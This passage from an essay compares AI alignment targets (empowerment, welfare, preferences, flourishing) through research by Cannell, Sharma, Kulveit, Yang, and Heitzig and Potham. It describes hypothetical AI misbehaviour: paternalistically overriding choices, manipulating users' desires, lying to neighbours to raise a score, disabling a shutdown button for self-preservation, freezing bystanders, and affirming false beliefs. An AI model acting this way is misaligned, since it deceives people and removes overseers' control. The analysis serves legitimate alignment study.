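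Cannell replied by restating his argument from instrumental convergence. He also pointed out that a simple objective can have rich results, since evolution produced all of human culture while selecting only for reproduction. But maximizing a different simple objective wouldn't necessarily produce the same things, or anything else people care about.

### Ending one's life

The hardest case in the discussion came from the commenter JenniferRM, who imagined someone who spends 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then decides, after careful thought, to die. Death reduces empowerment to zero, and Cannell agreed that an AI optimizing solely for this person's empowerment would never want them to give up. He suggested that by then the person might be too powerful for the AI's wishes to matter, or that an AI empowering humanity as a whole might tolerate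 some suicides because they would barely affect humanity's total empowerment.

One commenter in the thread replied that an AI has already failed a person if they have to overpower it or negotiate with it to get something they might reasonably want. The same would apply to smaller decisions, since the AI would also oppose someone who wanted only slightly less power than the maximum.

Cannell then defended the result. He is fairly confident that any successfully aligned AI would prevent suicide, including one that acts on people's idealized values, meaning roughly what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think. If so, the case counts in favor of empowerment. He imagines Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a small brain tumor. Before the accident, Bob would want someone to prevent it, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure if offered one. Cannell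 adds that greater knowledge and foresight make people care more about the long term, and that most people prefer that others not kill themselves, so even weak preferences against suicide would prevail once the AI combined everyone's values.

The example of Bob is persuasive for someone who is ill and can be cured, but JenniferRM's case involves no illness or suffering to remove. Zhao pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries, and considers it the right choice in some situations. The argument about combining everyone's values also allows other people's wishes to outweigh a person's decision about their own life, which is the kind of interference that empowerment was meant to avoid. All of these arguments test the AI's behavior against what people would want on reflection, so Cannell is relying on a version of the preference target to show that empowerment gives the right answer.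 Elsewhere in the thread, Cannell accepts that his convergence argument does not hold for agents who want to die.

### How a welfare maximizer overrides people

The standard objection to the welfare target is paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The risk depends on the account of welfare. An AI built on hedonism might discourage a novelist from finishing a book that makes her miserable, even though she would rather finish it than be happy. One built on an objective list might push a contented recluse to make friends. Adding autonomy to the list only partly solves the problem, because an AI that maximizes the total will sacrifice some of the person's autonomy whenever it expects a large enough gain in something else.

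Preference satisfaction can still be paternalistic, although it looks safer because it defers to what people want. An AI that treats choices as noisy evidence of preferences can overrule those choices. Suppose a person can go to one of two places, and the assistant starts out 90% sure that they would prefer the first. They ask for the second. If the assistant assumes that people ask for the wrong thing 20% of the time, it will still be about 69% sure that they prefer the first, and will take them there. If it assumes an error rate of 5%, its confidence in the first falls to about 32% and it does as they ask. So whether this assistant is paternalistic depends on how often it assumes people ask for the wrong thing.

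A welfare maximizer therefore interferes with choices it thinks are bad for the person, while an empowerment maximizer interferes with choices that close off options, even when those choices are good for the person. The preference version of welfare has an advantage because the person can correct it. If they keep asking for the second place, the assistant gets more evidence that they want it and eventually gives way. Telling a pure empowerment maximizer that you want a child gives it no reason to help, because its score does not depend on what you want.

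This advantage assumes that people have settled preferences for the AI to discover, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they often don't. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and between contexts. Some values may also have no common scale. A person deciding between a child and a demanding career may neither prefer one nor regard them as equal, so there would be no correct value of p for an assistant to estimate. And if having the child changes what the person cares about, it is unclear whether the assistant should serve their earlier or later preferences.

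Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose aligning it with the ideal of a good assistant, a standard that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This standard could address paternalism directly by forbidding the assistant to override a competent adult's decision about their own life, however sure it is that the decision is a mistake. A good human assistant, similarly, would not cancel the boss's wedding even if they were sure the marriage was a mistake. But people would have to agree on what the role requires, and they disagree about when helpful advice becomes interference.

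### Aligning AI with flourishing

Other researchers want to keep welfare as the target but define it more broadly. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a proposal from researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Flourishing here includes health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. The paper argues that satisfying preferences falls short of this because people may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

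They recognize that the proposal could become paternalistic. A system might contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push users towards a narrow set of values, and justify the pressure as kindness. To address this, they would let individuals and communities decide what the system should aim for. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes the AI to help bring their everyday actions into line with their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. A user who wants an AI that simply follows instructions could have one. The AI's role is modeled on that of a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client and gives frank advice but leaves the final decision to them.

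Consent deals with the clearest cases of imposition, but it helps less when people disagree with their earlier selves. Laukkonen and colleagues want models that can, when necessary, resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. Suppose someone asks an assistant in January to keep them working on a novel, then tells it in March to stop reminding them. They may be having a bad week, or they may have decided that the novel was a mistake. If the assistant keeps reminding them, it relies on its own judgment about which is true, because the permission from January does not settle the question.

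The proposal also treats human abilities as important. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest, as one measure of success, testing whether an assistant helps someone complete a task while also building the skills to do it alone later. An AI trained this way would share some of the empowerment researchers' aims, but it would value a skill for what it adds to the person's life and would have no reason to stop them from giving up other options to use that skill. So far the proposal is a research agenda without experiments of its own. Laukkonen and colleagues say that existing tests of flourishing mostly score answers to single questions, and that researchers would need to follow users over long periods to find out whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent on it.

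## Manipulation and loss of control under each target

An AI can avoid overriding a person's choice by changing what the person wants. Suppose someone wants to write a novel, and the AI's help would give them a 30% chance of finishing it. The AI could instead persuade them to want a good film every evening, which it can supply 95% of the time. Persuading them raises the AI's expected score from 0.3 to 0.95 if the score depends on the preferences they end up with, but gains it nothing if the score depends on the preferences they started with.

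The assistance game avoids this problem by assuming that θ never changes during the game. Real preferences do change, and a system trained on people's ratings learns to satisfy the preferences they have when they give the ratings. A designer could make the AI follow someone's earlier preferences instead, but it would then ignore a genuine change of mind.

### Making people hungrier for power

Byrnes sees a similar danger in empowerment. In a comment on Cannell's post, Byrnes imagines two ways an AI could give someone more power. It could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to the person on Tuesday, which would be good for that person. It could also spend Monday brainwashing the person to want power more, so that they are better at acquiring resources from Tuesday on, which Byrnes considers bad.

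Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would, almost by definition, find it more effective to produce the wealth itself than to brainwash someone into producing it. This is plausible, since a person could add little to what such an AI earns. But the AI could do both, and the reply doesn't address how people spend the wealth. Suppose a gift from the AI raises the number of things a person can do from 4 to 16, or from 2 bits to 4, and the person plans to put everything into a project that would leave them with 2 options, or 1 bit. A larger gift wouldn't help if they would spend that too, but talking them out of the project would preserve 3 bits. An AI that would block choices that close off options therefore also has a reason to argue people out of them, and they may not notice it doing so.

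The strength of this incentive depends on the exact measure. Channel capacity at a single moment gives an AI no reason to change anyone's motives, because it measures what people could do, regardless of what they want. The incentive appears once the AI also optimizes for people's future capacity, which depends on what they do in the meantime. Effective empowerment, which uses people's actual behavior, gives an AI a reason to make them indecisive. Someone who can reliably reach any of four destinations, but goes to the same one 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, has about 0.63 bits. An AI could triple that score, to 2 bits, by getting this person to choose at random.

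Cannell's reply also assumes that changing minds takes a lot of effort. But an assistant already talks to its user, and a few sentences take it much less effort than a fortune would.

### What people approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. This is different from having few options. For example, if an assistant drafts someone's public comment on a plan to clear a forest and misstates their position, their capacity is unchanged because they could still have written the comment themselves.

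Transcripts rarely show what a person really values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include an assistant confirming a delusion and a user handing over one personal decision after another. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

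Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

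In most of the cases involving false beliefs, the assistant emphatically agreed with suspicions users had voiced, rather than inventing any, and users built further on its agreement. In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways they seemed to regret, often by sending a message the assistant had written. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. The findings weaken the assumption that changing minds takes a lot of effort, at least for people already leaning towards a belief. They do not show that an assistant could give someone a new ambition.

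The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was above average even when the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret.

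So a system trained to win approval could learn to disempower people, because someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it. The effect on actual training is less clear. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a reward function fitted to people's preferences) that had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 responses to each, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model neither shared nor corrected the bias in the raw ratings.

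The ratings are limited evidence because they apply to whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give one, and don't show how the same people would have rated a different answer. Some users may also want to defer to an assistant, and the study's definition allows for deference that fits a person's values. A defender of preference satisfaction could add that a thumbs up is a poor measure of what someone would want on reflection, and the cases of regret support this. But measuring empowerment in bits would not detect the problem either, since a deluded person can have as many options as before.

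### Prosperity without influence

People can also be satisfied while they lose influence over society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. They say economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these systems need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers as pay, which gives businesses a reason to make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do and still survive.

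If AI does this work better and more cheaply, the systems no longer depend on people. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries funded by oil revenue, where the government can be less responsive to citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Fixing one system can weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost work to AI, people have an income, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

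Disempowerment might look like success at first. Suppose an economy grows twentyfold while the share that goes to people falls from 60% to 6%. People have twice as much to spend, but a tenth of their former share of economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They describe a government that might reduce crime and improve services while protests and elections gradually stop affecting what it does. In a later, worse stage, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, and people might struggle to meet their basic needs even in a rich economy.

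A welfare maximizer that measures pleasure or satisfied preferences could treat the early stage as an improvement, unless people mind losing influence. If welfare is instead a list of goods that includes self-government, the loss would lower it, but an AI could still accept that in exchange for enough of the other goods. Measuring each person's options could also miss the problem, although empowerment looks better suited to it. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a voter's empowerment would hardly fall if elections stopped mattering, and doubling the voter's income could more than make up for that loss by adding many new options.

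Giving each assistant the right target may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societal systems can drift away from human interests even while every AI does what its operator asked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Their argument does require AI that can replace people in nearly every role. It also relies on historical comparisons and economic reasoning, since no economy has ever run without human work.

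### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant can also take influence away from a bystander. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues simulated this on 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids. Each grid had a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, and whenever they reached one, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to help the user reach the current goal. Yang and colleagues call the second objective goal inference, although the assistant could see the user's goal.

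They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment over the episode was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 grids and gives the share in which this happened:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
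| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants left the bystander worse off in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another grid, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box.

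The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could move only the boxes next to it, and the small differences could be due to chance. The results differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The empowerment calculation already allows for those movements because it simulates futures in which the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it has less to gain from stopping them.

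If this explanation is right, the 27% partly reflects a simplification in the calculation. An assistant with a more accurate model of the bystander might find that freezing them does help the user. The table also shows only how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much.

One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximize the total. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, where a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. As a result, the user reached fewer goals and the bystander reached more. The objective weighted both people equally, but other weights are possible. It also requires the assistant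 to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

### An objective that counts everyone

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a different way to combine people's power. They draw on Sen's capability approach and replace channel capacity with the ability to achieve goals as the measure of power. Their AI models how a person would pursue a given goal but never estimates which goal they actually have.

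The calculation begins with one person and one possible goal. The AI estimates C, the probability that the person would reach the goal if they had it, discounted for each step it takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal the person is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

The AI then combines all of that person's possible goals into their individual power:

I = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all possible goals.

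The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham favor 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can certainly reach either of two goals has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals they choose has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Switches that do nothing a person could care about add nothing to the score if the list of goals leaves them out.

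The next step combines people:

P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people.

Here ξ is a positive number that sets how much extra weight the least powerful receive. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, each contributes 0.5 to the sum, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them then rises to 3 bits and the other falls to 0, the sum is 1.125 and P falls to about −0.17, even though their total has risen from 2 bits to 3. No gain for the first person could offset the second person's loss of their last bit. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three other people who started with 1 bit each could not offset it.

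Finally, the AI combines P over future times and possible outcomes, with a preference for power that is steady and certain. It usually chooses actions that score well on this total, but not always the best one. Heitzig and Potham include this restraint because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and maximizing it could damage those aspects.

This objective would count Yang and colleagues' bystander as much as the user. But it measures each person separately and adds up the results, so it might not capture the loss of collective influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure what groups can achieve together, but they don't develop the idea.

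### How such an AI might behave

Heitzig and Potham derive several predictions from toy models, most of them with one person and a few actions. In one model, the AI decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. A channel-capacity maximizer would offer as many as possible. Their AI stops at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this gives six options. The person would pick the one they want only about 60% of the time, so a menu that is best by this measure could still be confusing.

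The AI would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, the discounted probability that the person gets what they want is 0.891. If it waits for them to give the same order twice, and starts again when the two orders differ, the probability rises to 0.964. Requiring a third order lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay, so the AI asks for only one confirmation before obeying. It would also make binding promises about its own behavior where it could, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

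Another model gives the AI control over whether a person can use two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, the AI leaves the pause button on and disables the destroy button, since destruction would permanently end the help it provides. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and being able to pause the AI is worth 1 more bit. The AI then leaves the pause button on only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. People would therefore keep this control as long as they rarely used it, and they could lose it if the AI overestimated its own usefulness. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down or become corrupted, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. They do not prove that it would then leave the destroy button on.

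Some of Heitzig and Potham's other predictions are conjectures they haven't formally analyzed. They expect the AI to follow useful social norms and to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others. They also think it might mislead people about each other. For example, two neighbors might each be willing to help repair a shared road only if they expected the other to help. An AI could falsely tell each neighbor that the other had already agreed. Both would get the road they wanted, so the deception would raise their scores. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own predictions.

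They have not tested the objective on real people or in large environments, and they call for independent attempts to break it. They identify the list of possible goals as one weakness, because a designer who divides one kind of goal into more variations than another gives that kind more weight.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle ground between empowerment and goal inference. The AI would start with equal weights on all possible goals and adjust them as it learned what a person wanted. It would be a pure empowerment maximizer if it never learned, and close to an assistant that infers goals if it learned quickly. A designer could choose any point in between by changing how quickly the AI learns and forgets.

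The earlier choice between two travel plans shows the effect of this. Plan A lets a person choose among four destinations but works only half the time, and plan B takes them to destination 1 for certain. With ζ = 2 and equal weights on the four destinations, the plans tie. If the AI learns that the person probably wants destination 1, it chooses plan B, which a channel-capacity maximizer would never choose. Similarly, telling this AI that you want a child would give it a reason to help. But learned weights bring back the risks of goal inference. The AI could learn the wrong goal. And if it scores the future by the weights it expects to have by then, it gains from steering people towards goals that are easy to achieve, as with the would-be novelist who settles for films.
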